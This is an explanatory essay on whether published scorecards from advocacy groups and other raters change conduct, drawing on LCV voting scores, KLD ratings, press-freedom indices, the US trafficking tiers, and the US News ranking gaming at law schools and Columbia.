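# Do scorecards from advocacy groups change how officials and companies act?

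## What a scorecard is and how to tell whether it works

A scorecard is a published grade, percentage or rank that an outside group gives to named people or bodies, on criteria the group chose. Advocacy groups grade members of Congress on their environmental votes and governments on their treatment of journalists, and some have begun to grade politicians and AI developers on AI safety. Commercial firms and international bodies publish similar ratings. In *Shamed and Able* (2007), Chatterji and Toffel cited a count of more than 183 public lists, across 38 countries, that rate or rank companies. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cited a review that had found more than 160 indices comparing countries. The group that gives a grade is the rater, and the legislator, company or government that receives it is the rated party.

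Advocacy groups publish grades in the hope that the rated parties will behave better, but people disagree about whether this works. Some hold that public grades change conduct because legislators, companies and governments care about their reputations. Others expect mostly gaming, or raising the grade without improving what the rater set out to measure. A common form of gaming is symbolic compliance, in which the rated party adopts the policy or paperwork that the rater looks for but carries on as before. Still others think a grade matters only when someone imposes a sanction because of it, such as a primary challenge or a withdrawn investment.

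### Who rates whom

The oldest rating discussed here is the legislative scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an American environmental group that has graded members of Congress since 1970. Each year a panel of about two dozen experts recommends which votes to count. A vote that a group counts is called a scored vote, and some groups warn legislators beforehand with a notice called a key-vote alert. Under LCV's *Methodology*, a member's score is the number of pro-environment votes divided by the number of scored votes, leaving out excused absences. An unexcused absence counts as a vote against the environment. A senator who takes the group's side on 15 of 19 scored votes gets 79%. Cama reported in *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard* (2026) that LCV used 66 votes for the 2025 edition and that 118 Democrats scored 100%.

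Some legislative scorecards count more than votes. In years when Congress did not vote on a bill that LCV thought important, the group has sometimes scored whether members cosponsored it, meaning they signed on as formal supporters. End Citizens United (2026), a campaign against the influence of money in politics, scores members on votes, cosponsorships and whether they refuse donations from corporate political action committees. These scorecards are mainly for constituents. LCV (2026) gives readers two phone scripts, one for thanking a high scorer and one for expressing disappointment to a low scorer.

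Corporate sustainability ratings have a different readership. KLD Research & Analytics, a commercial firm whose ratings later passed to the financial data company MSCI, rated large American companies every year. Its main audience was socially responsible investors, who choose shares partly on a company's conduct, Sharkey and Bromley wrote in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (2015). The environmental part of the rating had 14 yes-or-no items, of which seven were "strengths", such as pollution prevention and recycling, and seven were "concerns", such as hazardous waste and substantial emissions.

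Press-freedom indices rate whole countries. The best known comes from Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a Paris-based organization that has ranked countries since 2002 and now covers 180 countries and territories. According to the Communication Initiative's *World Press Freedom Index*, RSF combines a tally of abuses against journalists and media outlets with a long questionnaire answered by journalists, researchers and human rights defenders. Journalists, diplomats and the ranked governments can all look up a country's place, and other organizations report the results. For example, UNRIC's *Press Freedom Index* (2026), a news item from a United Nations information centre, led with the record low in press freedom and Norway's first place.

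### From a list of items to a grade

An indicator is one item that a rater judges and counts towards a grade, such as one vote or one published policy. A composite score is a single number or letter that combines several indicators. To build one, the rater puts every indicator on a common scale, gives each a weight, and adds them up:

composite score = (weight 1 × indicator 1) + (weight 2 × indicator 2) + …

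LCV uses a simple method in which each vote scores one or zero and all votes have equal weight, though it rarely counts a vote twice. RSF gives each country five scores from 0 to 100, for the political, legal, economic and sociocultural conditions of journalism and for journalists' safety, and weights them equally.

Giving every item equal weight is itself a judgement that the items matter equally. According to the OECD handbook, weights "are essentially value judgements" whichever statistical method produces them. The choice of indicators is open to the same criticism. *The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* (2026), published in the French review Conflits, accepts that RSF is an indispensable watchdog but objects that such a ranking can reflect a particular, often Western, vision, and asks for more local indicators.

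Adding up scores also lets a good result on one indicator hide a bad one on another. Under RSF's rule, a country with 90 on four of the five conditions and 40 on safety averages 80, the same as a country with 80 on all five, though a reporter would probably not consider them equivalent. A rater can reduce this effect by multiplying the five scores and taking the fifth root, which lowers the first country to about 76.5 and leaves the second at 80. Few casual readers will know which method the rater used.

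Turning a number into a letter or category loses more information. If a group gives an A for any score of 90 or above, a 90 gets the same grade as a 100 but a different grade from an 89. To study KLD's ratings, Chatterji and Toffel sorted firms into two groups and called an initial rating poor only if it contained concerns and no strengths, so a firm with five concerns and one strength went into the better group.

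A rank shows a country's position relative to others but not its score. If a country scored 70 two years in a row and treated its journalists the same in both, it would still fall five places if five countries just below it improved to 71. A government can also climb the table while jailing more reporters, if other countries get worse faster. RSF (2026) reported that the average score across all countries had never been so low, and that the United States had fallen seven places. Because that fall depends partly on what other countries did, the American score is a better measure of how far press freedom declined in the United States.

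### Four routes from a grade to conduct

A scorecard has no effect until somebody reacts to it. Legislative scorecards are aimed most openly at voters. A constituent learns that a member has a low score, complains, and may vote for someone else. For this to work, voters have to see the score, care about the subject, and have an acceptable alternative on the ballot.

A scorecard can matter even if only a few funders or investors use it. Besides informing voters, LCV's 2021 scores were a key data point in deciding which incumbents the group would help or oppose in the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Conservation Group Rates Lawmakers Amid Energy Policy Debates*. Investors can respond to a company's rating by selling its shares. In 2006 KLD downgraded Coca-Cola over labor and environmental practices in developing countries, and TIAA-CREF, an American pension manager that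 relied on KLD's ratings for one of its funds, sold more than $50 million of the company's stock. Governments also have investors to consider. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) reports a survey experiment in which a country's place in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking shaped professional investors' view of investment opportunities there.

A third route is through peers and the press. A company can see from a published rating where it stands against its rivals and which of them it might copy. Journalists can write about the lowest scorers without doing their own research. Kelley and Simmons (2019), in their *Introduction* to a set of studies of country rankings, put most weight on this kind of repeated comparison, which they thought makes governments more concerned about their own and their country's reputation.

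Last, a scorecard can work through staff inside the rated body. An environmental manager who has wanted a new filter for years can use a bad rating to make the case to the board, and some employees would rather not work for a company with a bad reputation. Doshi and colleagues found something similar in the Indian government, where several agencies worked together to improve the country's place in the World Bank ranking.

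These routes lead to different expectations. If scorecards work through voters, a legislator in a safe seat has little reason to respond, though a group that funds primary challengers might still move that legislator. If they work through staff, a rating could change a company's practice even if no investor reads it.

### Why a rising grade proves little

Raters often report that scores have risen since they began rating. Even where this is true, there are several mundane explanations, including gaming.

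The rated party may have been improving anyway. New technology, new regulation or a change of management can cut pollution with no help from a rater. Chatterji and Toffel met this problem in their own data, which followed 653 American firms from 1999 to 2004. KLD first rated some of these firms when it widened its coverage in 2001 and 2003, and it never rated the others. In the two years before any of them had a rating, regulatory penalties per dollar of sales were already falling faster among the firms that KLD was about to rate. Anyone who looked only at the years after the rating could have given KLD credit for a trend that was under way before it arrived. (The difference disappeared once Chatterji and Toffel dropped seven unusual firms.)

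Low scores can also improve through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad or good results to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed. A factory that has a spill in March will look bad in that year's rating and better in the next, whether or not anybody read the rating. Raters and the newspapers that report on them focus most on the worst performers, which are the most likely to have had an unusually bad year.

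The criteria can also change. Eos reported in *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans* that Senate Republicans' LCV scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017. LCV based the 2017 scores on 19 Senate votes, eight of which were on confirming the new administration's nominees. Republican senators could score lower without changing their views, because those eight votes were on people chosen by a president of their own party. Some of the fall is probably real and some comes from the selection of votes, but the two annual scores are not enough to tell how much each contributed. RSF's claim of a record low in 25 years has a milder version of the same weakness, because it compares scores from before and after RSF introduced a new method in 2022.

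A better grade does not always mean better conduct. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that the "concerns" listed by the ratings firm KLD summarized a firm's past environmental performance fairly well, but that its "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution or violations. A firm that collected strengths would have improved its rating but might not have polluted less. Careful studies therefore measure conduct with data the rater does not produce. *Shamed and Able* used the toxic emissions that firms must by law report to the Environmental Protection Agency and the penalties they incurred for breaking environmental rules.

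### What a comparison can establish

Researchers usually address this problem with a comparison group of similar people or bodies that nobody rated, whose record gives an estimate of what would have happened without the rating. In an invented example, a rater gives poor environmental grades to 50 chemical firms. Each emits 1,000 tons of toxic waste in the year of the grades and 900 tons the year after, a cut of 10%. Over the same period, 50 similar but unrated firms each go from 1,000 tons to 940, a cut of 6%. Whatever led the unrated firms to cut presumably affected the rated ones too, so the rating can account for at most 10 − 6 = 4 percentage points of the rated firms' cut. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's.

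Even the 4 points depend on the two groups being alike. Suppose the rated firms normally emitted 970 tons but emitted more than usual in the year the rater looked. A 6% cut from their normal level would have taken them to about 912 tons with no rating, so the rating would account for only 12 tons, or a little over 1 point. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before the rating, as Chatterji and Toffel did.

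The comparison can also understate a rating's effect, because unrated firms may clean up when their rivals have ratings or when they expect to be rated next. Sharkey and Bromley looked for this among firms that KLD had not rated. According to Chicago Booth Review (2015), they found that unrated firms in highly regulated industries also cut pollution when more of their peers had ratings. If the rating caused 2 of the unrated firms' 6 points, it caused 6 points among the rated firms, in addition to those 2 among the unrated firms. The ceiling of 4 holds only if the rating did not affect the comparison group.

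A field experiment addresses the first of these problems directly by assigning the treatment, such as a report card, at random among real people or places, so that the treated and untreated groups differ at the outset only by chance. Regression to the mean then affects both groups equally. Spillover can still occur, and researchers try to limit it by choosing people or places far enough apart. Researchers can seldom randomize an established scorecard, because the rater has already graded everyone. The LCV scores every member of Congress, except in special cases such as the Speaker of the House, who votes only at his or her discretion.

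Researchers then look for events that happen to resemble random assignment. KLD, for example, extended its ratings to all members of two stock market indices. The companies had no say in this, so a company's pollution did not determine whether it was rated. Index membership is correlated with size, however, so Chatterji and Toffel had to adjust for employment, revenue and assets. They claimed only that their design came closer to a randomized experiment. Survey experiments, like the one with investors, do randomize, but they measure what people think after seeing a ranking, not whether a government changes its rules.

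### Borrowing evidence from other raters

Much of the better evidence concerns raters that are not advocacy groups. KLD was a business, and the World Bank is an international body. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons found that the United States government's monitoring of human trafficking in other countries had important effects on whether those countries made trafficking a crime. These findings may not apply to advocacy groups.

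For a scorecard to work, the rated party has to depend on someone who reads the grade. KLD could count on this because funds based on its ratings held more than $10 billion. An advocacy group can reach its members, its donors and the audience of any press coverage it gets, but a legislator who never expected their support loses little by scoring zero.

A scorecard's influence also depends on who issues it. A government that grades other governments can also withhold aid or trade from them, so any effect of the American trafficking reports may come partly from American power, which no campaign group has. Kelley and Simmons, in the 2019 article, listed the rater's authority among the sources of a ranking's influence, but left open which kinds of rater can use rankings effectively and on which issues.

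The rated party must also be able to improve without giving up too much. Some of the pollution cuts that Sharkey and Bromley described were cheap. One electronics firm reduced its lead emissions by replacing its solder plating baths every 24 months instead of every 18. A legislator spends no money to cast a vote, but may lose the seat by voting against the party or the district, and a grade has to outweigh that risk.

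The nearest match among the country rankings is the Aid Transparency Index, a small ranking of aid donors run by a nongovernmental organization. *A Race to the Top?* (Honig and Weaver 2019) attributed the index's influence to professional norms, learning inside the aid agencies and pressure among donors. So a group without money or formal power can have an effect, but in this case the agencies' own staff took up the standard. A group that grades hostile legislators, or companies whose profits depend on the graded conduct, cannot assume that anyone inside will do the same.

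## The view that a public grade changes conduct

The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons have made the fullest case that a published grade can change what a government does, even if nobody punishes it for a bad one. They think grades work mainly by social pressure, because governments and their officials want others to think well of them. In *Global Performance Indicators*, Kelley and Simmons (2020) described such ratings as attempts to "regulate" by powerful but noncoercive means. Their main evidence comes from the Trafficking in Persons Report, in which the US State Department has graded other governments since 2001 on their efforts against human trafficking.

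### From a grade to a new law

Few outsiders will read a long account of how every country's police, courts, border guards and shelters handle trafficking. A column of grades takes seconds to scan, and anyone can use it to compare a country with its neighbors or with its own record the year before. In their 2015 article, Kelley and Simmons argued that governments therefore respond differently to ratings than to words alone. They expected the most from a "bright line" between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, such as a blacklist, which lets readers see which side a country is on without knowing anything about trafficking.

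Grades are also easy for the press to report and for campaigners to quote. News stories that mentioned both a country and trafficking became significantly more common after the country appeared in the American report, even when Kelley and Simmons allowed for its wealth, population and level of democracy. In 2006 more than 3,000 people signed a petition, timed for the report's release, asking the Israeli government to stamp out trafficking, according to Kelley's case study *Israel* (2017).

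Trafficking is usually the responsibility of a particular minister or department, so a low grade for the country reflects partly on them. They may fear for their careers, or dislike being listed with governments they look down on, and they can try to change something before next year's report. Officials in countries with good grades also risk losing them. In February 2005 Ghana's minister for women and children's affairs learned that the country could lose the top grade, Tier 1, if it did not pass an anti-trafficking law. She said, "We must keep Tier 1."

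The State Department's yearly inquiry also means that somebody in each government has to find answers about trafficking. Before it began, most governments did not systematically collect figures on trafficking, or would not share them. The inquiry also gives people who already wanted reform a new argument for it. In Israel, the State Department gave an award to Rachel Gershuni, a campaigner against trafficking. Kelley credits the award with helping her get a hearing from the government, which later appointed her its anti-trafficking coordinator.

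In Kelley's *Scorecard Diplomacy* (2017), the rater's own staff play a large part in how grades change conduct. American diplomats meet ministers, recommend changes to the law and pay for shelters. Kelley thinks that public criticism may get officials' attention without producing reform, but that officials worried about a grade are more willing to listen to advice. She calls this combination of repeated public grading, ordinary diplomacy and practical help "scorecard diplomacy".

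### The tiers and the laws

The State Department grades each government's efforts against trafficking, not the amount of trafficking in the country. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst. In 2004 the department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3 for countries at risk of falling to Tier 3. The first report covered 79 countries, and later reports covered nearly every country.

Kelley and Simmons studied whether and when each country made trafficking a crime. They counted a law as complete only if it covered both sex and labor trafficking of men, women and children and set minimum sentences of three to five years. Fewer than 10% of countries had criminalized trafficking when the United States began grading them, and about 70% had done so roughly a decade later. The rise alone is weak evidence that the grades changed conduct, because in 2000 the United Nations adopted a protocol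 that requires its parties to criminalize trafficking, and about 157 states had ratified it by autumn 2013.

Kelley and Simmons therefore looked at the countries that still had no complete law in each year from 2000 to 2011. They estimated how much more likely a country was to pass one if it had appeared in the report than if the State Department had not yet graded it. They held constant whether a country had ratified the UN protocol, its civil liberties, the share of women in its parliament, the share of nearby countries with a law, and how much information about it was available.

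Graded countries were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely as ungraded ones to pass a complete law in any given year. In a hypothetical case where an ungraded country has a 3% chance each year, it has about a 14% chance of passing the law within five years, while a country with 3.6 times the yearly chance has about 44%. The estimate is imprecise, since the standard error that Kelley and Simmons reported for the 3.6 implies a range of roughly 1.9 to 7.

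The effect also differed by grade:

| Grade | Share of all yearly ratings | Yearly likelihood of a complete law, compared with ungraded countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18% | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | about half | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 21% | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | about 11% | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The "bright line" argument predicts the jump from Tier 2 to the watch list. A country's first fall to the watch list or Tier 3 had little effect on the chance of a law in the following year, but had about doubled it by the third year. The delay is plausible because parliaments are slow.

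The ungraded countries may not be a fair comparison. Until 2009 the State Department graded a country only if it had reliable information on at least 100 or so trafficking cases there, and a government with few known cases has less reason to legislate. Kelley and Simmons found that the severity of trafficking did not predict which countries passed laws, though they had only one UN estimate of severity for all the years. They also found no sign that the department chose countries by their aid, trade or wealth. Their main results held when they left out the first four years of reports, or the members of the European Union.

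Some of the pattern could also arise if the department gave its grades to countries that were about to act anyway. This is a real concern for Tier 1. Kelley and Simmons think these countries legislated to protect a good grade, but a government already working hard against trafficking would earn Tier 1 and pass a law even without the grade. The same explanation does not fit Tier 3, because governments with low grades were on the whole more repressive and corrupt, and repressive governments were less likely to criminalize trafficking. Kelley and Simmons did find one apparent exception, Jordan, which the United States seems to have moved to the watch list to speed up a law already on its way.

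The timing of the laws is further evidence. Kelley wrote in *Scorecard diplomacy*, a Brookings Institution article with the same title as the book, that countries tend to pass these laws just before the deadline for the next report. A general trend towards criminalization, or the UN protocol, would not produce a rush at that time of year.

None of this shows that fewer people were trafficked. Kelley says the data are too poor to tell, and she claims only that the grading changed what governments did. Passing a law also doesn't mean enforcing it, and a government could pass one mainly to satisfy the State Department.

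### What officials said in private

To study officials' motives, Kelley used the American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released. About 8,500 of the quarter-million cables mention trafficking, and in these embassy staff described conversations that neither side expected to become public. Kelley also drew on interviews with 90 people from governments, nongovernmental organizations and international bodies.

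Many of the officials in the cables talked about their country's standing. A French official was incredulous that France could end up in Tier 2 "with Nigeria". The secretary general of Oman's foreign ministry called the 2008 grade a "knife in the back" of a friend and canceled a meeting with an American delegation about civil nuclear power. Omani officials took notes on what would earn them a better grade, and the country passed a law against trafficking that year.

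In 2005 Jamaica's national security minister asked American diplomats exactly what the country had to do to get a "passing grade". The government made several reforms before the State Department reassessed the grade that September, and it issued a proud press release when Jamaica reached Tier 2 in 2007. In 2008 Pakistan's interior ministry similarly credited its minister with getting the country off the watch list.

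These records show that officials noticed the grades and disliked bad ones, but they are weaker evidence of how often grades lead to reform. The American diplomats who wrote the cables had some interest in believing that their own report mattered. Kelley also wrote case studies of 15 countries, choosing ones with plenty of cables, which probably favored places where the United States had been more active. Kelley (2017), in *Case selection and methodology*, acknowledged that these countries had improved more than others and that she had not chosen them to test whether the grading works overall.

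### When a grade should work

Kelley does not expect every government to respond. She argues that the response depends on how visible and credible the criticism is, how much the government minds it, and whether officials can give the subject enough priority to act.

Regular publication helps a public grade change conduct. A government can wait out a single bad headline, but it knows another report is coming next summer. Grading every country also makes it harder for a government to complain that the rater has singled it out. The rater also has to offer a next step, such as a law that officials can pass before the next report, and sometimes money or training for governments that are willing to act but lack the means.

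Kelley (2017), in *Honduras*, attributes the slow progress there to competition from other priorities, in a country where poverty, crime and corruption were rampant. In Israel, which passed its law in 2006, the foreign minister told the Americans that frequent elections had made it hard to keep the subject on the agenda. The book uses Zimbabwe, which had only a partial law by 2014, as its example of a government that cared little about the damage to its reputation.

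The State Department has found credibility the hardest condition to meet. Kelley and Simmons called the tiers "hardly scientific", though they cited other scholars who considered the tiers the most trusted measure of governments' performance on trafficking. Critics say that countries get better grades when the United States has a strategic interest in them. When Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy interviewed Kelley about the 2019 report, its first question was about this criticism.

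Factual disputes can also weaken a grade. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2022), Israeli officials were angry that Israel had been left in Tier 2, and angrier that the report's opening section featured the case of a Palestinian woman who had died. The report said Israel had not recognized her as a trafficking victim, while the officials said she had been in the process of gaining asylum. American officials apologized in private. The grade still mattered to Israel 21 years after the first report, but the dispute gave its officials something to discuss besides their own record.

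### Aid and American power

The most serious objection to the trafficking evidence is that governments may have responded to American power rather than to the grade. American law calls for cutting some aid to Tier 3 governments and opposing their loans from international lenders, unless the president waives the penalty. Even a government that receives no aid may want American trade or military support.

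Kelley and Simmons took up the objection in *From Scrutiny to Shame* (2012), an early version of their study, where they asked whether social pressure still has an effect after allowing for material sanctions. Part of their answer is that the United States has rarely imposed sanctions over a grade. This is not very persuasive on its own, because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out.

Kelley and Simmons's statistics are better evidence that fear of losing American aid is unlikely to explain most of the result. Aid had little effect on whether a country outside the report criminalized trafficking, and countries that did so did not receive more aid afterwards. Among countries that received no American aid, those in the report were still about 2.2 times as likely to criminalize trafficking, though the range of uncertainty, roughly 0.9 to 5.6, includes no effect. When Kelley and Simmons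 measured aid as a share of the economy instead, the estimate was 3.4 and clearly distinguishable from no effect.

Israel is Kelley's main example of a government moved by shame. It received billions of dollars in American aid. When the first report put it in Tier 3 in 2001, a parliamentary committee called an urgent meeting, citing concern about economic sanctions, but the law did not allow any sanctions for another two years. After Israel moved up to Tier 2, where no sanctions applied, its officials kept trying to reach Tier 1. In 2009 the deputy foreign minister was still complaining about sharing a grade with "states like Afghanistan, Jordan, and Botswana".

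The same case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a grade from that of the diplomatic pressure that came with it. In 2006 the State Department moved Israel down to the watch list, and the American ambassador said that an upgrade would require a law against labor trafficking. The US attorney general raised the subject with the prime minister, and the ambassador lobbied the leaders of several parties. Parliament passed the law in October. Kelley does not claim that the grade did this alone. She calls concern about reputation "catalytic", meaning that it makes a government more receptive to diplomats, campaigners and offers of help.

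The best evidence that the grade itself matters comes from comparing the trafficking report with another American report. The State Department had criticized countries over trafficking for years in its annual human rights report, which gave no grades, and Kelley found that this criticism had not provoked such reactions. The same government issued both reports, so American power cannot be the whole explanation. But the trafficking report also brought a dedicated office, frequent meetings with ministers and the possibility of sanctions.

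Kelley's reply therefore refutes the claim that governments acted only to save their aid. But all the grades in the trafficking data came from the State Department, so the data cannot show how governments would have responded to the same grades from an advocacy group with no embassies. Kelley concedes that American strength "may even be a prerequisite", though she says some weak raters have also used scorecards effectively.

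## The view that public ratings are mostly gamed

People who expect ratings to be mostly gamed can agree with Kelley and Simmons that officials and companies care about their grades. But they argue that a minister who badly wants a better grade will look for the quickest way to get one, which is seldom the reform the rater had in mind.

People who hold this view argue that a campaign group cannot sit in on a company's engineering meetings, so it scores things it can look up, such as published policies and staff numbers. It picks these because they have usually gone along with good conduct, but that was when few people had a reason to produce them for show. A detailed safety policy may once have been a sign that a company took safety seriously, but after a rater starts giving points for safety policies, a company may just hire someone to write one.

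On this view, rated parties game the most influential scorecards hardest, and a scorecard that nobody reads does little harm. Colin Diver, a former president of Reed College, which refuses to send data to the US News college rankings, wrote that rankings create "powerful incentives to manipulate data and distort institutional behavior". Thaddeus's *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking* (2022), a mathematician's study of his own university's figures, opens with that quotation.

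### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The best-known version of the argument is Campbell's law, which the American social psychologist Donald Campbell set out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). It holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a teaching program in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors had pupils spend lessons memorizing answers to questions on the test, so the scores no longer showed how much the pupils had learned.

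Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, made a narrower point about monetary policy in 1975. He argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control, an idea now called Goodhart's law. For example, a central bank may notice that a measure of the money supply predicts inflation and try to hold that measure down. Banks and their customers then move money into forms that the measure leaves out, and it stops predicting inflation. The popular version, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

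Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its value as information when it becomes a target. Campbell's law adds that the activity being measured can also get worse. Neither law covers the size of the effect, which presumably depends on how much the rated party has at stake and how easily it can raise its score.

### Law schools and the US News formula

The most detailed study of how this happens is about American law schools, which the magazine US News & World Report ranked every year. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than a hundred deans, professors and other staff for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). By "reactivity" the two meant that people change their behavior because somebody is measuring it. Many of the staff described planning around the magazine's formula.

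In the mid-2000s, US News based 40% of a law school's score on surveys of its reputation, 25% on how selective it was, 20% mostly on graduates' employment, and 15% on spending and other resources. Reputation was slow to change. But half of the selectivity part came from new students' median score on the LSAT, the law school admission test, which a school could raise within a year by admitting different people.

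Schools therefore spent more on scholarships for applicants with high LSAT scores, and some of that money would otherwise have gone to students who needed it. Admissions officers also had reason to give the test more weight than they thought it deserved.

Because US News used the median score, a school could raise its figure without changing whom it taught. In a hypothetical class of 200 students, the median lies between the 100th and 101st scores, counting from the bottom. If the school enrols the 20 lowest scorers in a part-time program, which US News at that time left out of the calculation, the median of the remaining 180 lies between the original 110th and 111th scores. Espeland and Sauder found schools doing this. Others encouraged applications from people they were unlikely to admit, because rejecting them made the school look more selective.

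Employment figures were even easier for law schools to improve. US News counted graduates as employed even if their jobs had nothing to do with law, and some schools hired their own graduates for temporary work. Careers staff also had to track down former students and record their jobs, which left less time to advise current students.

Espeland and Sauder treated gaming as one effect of the rankings, alongside changes in how schools spent money and how staff understood their jobs. Interviews are good evidence of how gaming works and what people felt they had to do, since deans have little reason to invent embarrassing stories about their own schools. But interviews can't show reliably how much the rankings changed schools overall, because US News ranked nearly every accredited school and so left no comparison group. Some schools might have given more scholarships to high scorers anyway.

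### From shifting effort to false data

Gaming ranges from choices many people would defend to outright fraud. At the mild end, the rated party moves effort towards whatever the rater counts. In 2004 TheyWorkForYou, a website run by the charity mySociety, began publishing how often each British member of Parliament (MP) spoke, voted and asked ministers written questions. MPs have accused each other of this kind of gaming since soon afterwards.

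In June 2006 Peter Luff, a Conservative MP, complained to the House of Commons that members were asking far too many questions, some of them just to look busy. Hansard (2006), the official record, quotes him calling the website TheyWorkForYou "chief among the villains", though "well-meaning". The site ranked David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, 323rd of 644 MPs for written questions and 628th for attending votes. Luff thought this a poor guide to Cameron's work. Mark Harper, another Conservative, said the league table put new members in particular under "incredible pressure".

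Luff's figures do not fit the complaint as well as he suggested. The Commons office that handles questions dealt with an average of 302 a day in 2000–01 and 460 a day in 2001–02, so the first big jump came before the website existed. The number then stayed between 456 and 472 until 2004–05, the year the site started, and rose to 596 in 2005–06. The site may have contributed to that second jump, but the 2005 general election had also brought in new members, and MPs were making more use of electronic submission. A few MPs also asked many of the questions. On one day in June 2005, four MPs had asked 47% of the ordinary written questions.

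Later numbers are inconclusive. The Hansard Society, a British charity that studies Parliament, counts an average of about 296 written questions a day for sessions between 2010 and 2024, well below the 474 a day that the government reported in 2006. By then TheyWorkForYou had dropped its rankings. But The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) reported that questions doubled in 2025, five years after the site also removed the counts. Commons clerks blamed AI, though part of the rise must also come from the 2024 election, which reduced sitting days in the comparison year. The Hansard Society still lists comparative statistics on sites such as TheyWorkForYou as one possible cause of the long-term rise, along with larger staffs.

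Tofallis, Dunk and Spencer (2022) wrote in *A Multidimensional Ranking of Members of Parliament* that MPs had attended votes and spoken in debates to improve their statistics, but their paper did not measure this. Royston Smith, who came last for activity among new members, denied doing so, telling The Independent that he would not neglect his constituents to climb the rankings (*Tory MP Royston Smith is least active among Parliament's new members*). The MPs' accusations are plausible, and some of the accusers were admitting a fault of their own profession, but nobody has shown how many questions MPs asked because of the website.

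Meeting the letter of an indicator while defeating its purpose is more serious, as the law schools did when they hired their own graduates. Luff described a similar practice in Parliament, where MPs signed blank question forms and left their researchers to fill them in. An answered question counted the same on TheyWorkForYou whether or not the MP had read it. Officials roughly estimated that when they queried a question and asked the MP to come and discuss it, only about 30% did.

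A rated party can also try to influence the rater. Law schools sent glossy brochures to the professors and lawyers who filled in the US News reputation surveys, and who often knew little about a distant school except its rank the year before. The World Bank had a worse problem with its business ranking, which it dropped in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data. The MPs' complaints about TheyWorkForYou are harder to classify. On 18 August 2006, seven weeks after Luff's speech, TheyWorkForYou's *New features over the last couple of months* (2006) announced that "woolly text" had replaced the rankings. Tofallis and colleagues attribute the change to the debates in Parliament, while mySociety's *Publishing less* (2020) attributes it to the limits of the data. Both may be right, because a rated party can have a selfish motive for making a fair criticism.

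The most serious form of gaming is submitting false data, which is easiest when the rated party supplies its own figures. Columbia University entered the US News ranking in 18th place in 1988 and rose to second in the 2022 edition. It reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, a higher share than any other university in the top 100. Thaddeus, a professor there, checked the university's online course directory and estimated the true figure at between 62.7% and 66.9%.

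Columbia also said that all of its full-time faculty had a doctorate or the equivalent in their field. Thaddeus found 69 who did not, including a Nobel laureate, so the figure could be at most about 96%. Columbia reported 173 part-time faculty outside the medical school to US News and 1,662 to the federal government. All the discrepancies Thaddeus found in the student and faculty data favored Columbia.

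Columbia sent US News no data in 2022. That September its provost, Mary Boyce, said that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and faculty degrees, according to I Love the Upper West Side's *Following Controversy, Columbia Drops to No. 18 on U.S. News List*. She did not say that anyone had falsified figures, although BestColleges' *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking* used the word "falsifying" in a heading. Columbia fell 16 places, back to 18th, but because it had submitted no data that year, the drop does not measure how much the wrong figures had raised its rank.

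An advocacy group that scores legislators' votes faces little risk of this kind, because the legislature publishes the votes. A group that grades companies on their answers to a questionnaire faces much the same risk as US News.

### Which points a company buys first

The simplest argument for expecting gaming is about cost. In a hypothetical example, a campaign group grades a company on 20 indicators worth five points each. The company can meet ten of them by publishing a document, such as a policy or a risk assessment, at $10,000 each. The other ten require a change in practice, such as installing new equipment or giving a safety officer the power to stop work, at $200,000 each. Meeting any indicator is worth $50,000 to the company in better press and easier recruitment.

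The company will publish all ten documents, which costs $100,000, brings $500,000 in benefits and earns a score of 50 out of 100. It will not change any practice, because each change would cost $200,000 and bring only $50,000 in benefits. The rater can then report that the company has gone from 0 to 50, although its practices have not changed. A rival that spent $1 million on five of the practice changes and published nothing would score only 25.

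The rater can give each practice indicator three times the weight of a document. The ten documents are then worth 25 points and the rival's five changes are worth 37.5, so the rival scores higher. Documents still cost less per point, $4,000 compared with about $26,700, so a company that looks only at the grade will still pay for them first. Reweighting makes the grade more informative but may not change what the company does.

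The company might make some changes anyway. Suppose a piece of equipment would save $170,000 in accidents and insurance. The company would not buy it for $200,000 without the grade, but the extra $50,000 from the grade makes the purchase worthwhile. A grade can therefore bring about real improvements where the rated party was already close to making them, even if it produces a lot of paperwork elsewhere. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for voting records, factory emissions and government policy.

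### What gaming can leave behind

Defenders of ratings reply that laws and policies adopted for show can be useful later. A law that a government passed to please the State Department remains in force, and a new prosecutor can use it. Employees and journalists can quote a published company policy when managers break it, and the U.S. Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public promises deceive consumers.

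The dispute over Columbia's ranking had a modest benefit. Most leading American universities publish a standard set of figures called the Common Data Set, but Columbia used to keep its own for internal use. In September 2022, after the dispute, it released two of these data sets, so anyone can now check its numbers more easily than Thaddeus could.

Scrutiny can also change conduct directly. PSA Parliaments, a group of academics who study legislatures, reports evidence that MPs, especially women, became reluctant to claim expenses when under scrutiny. It is hard to say whether their conduct improved, because an MP who stops claiming for luxuries saves public money, but one who is afraid to claim for legitimate costs may serve constituents less well.

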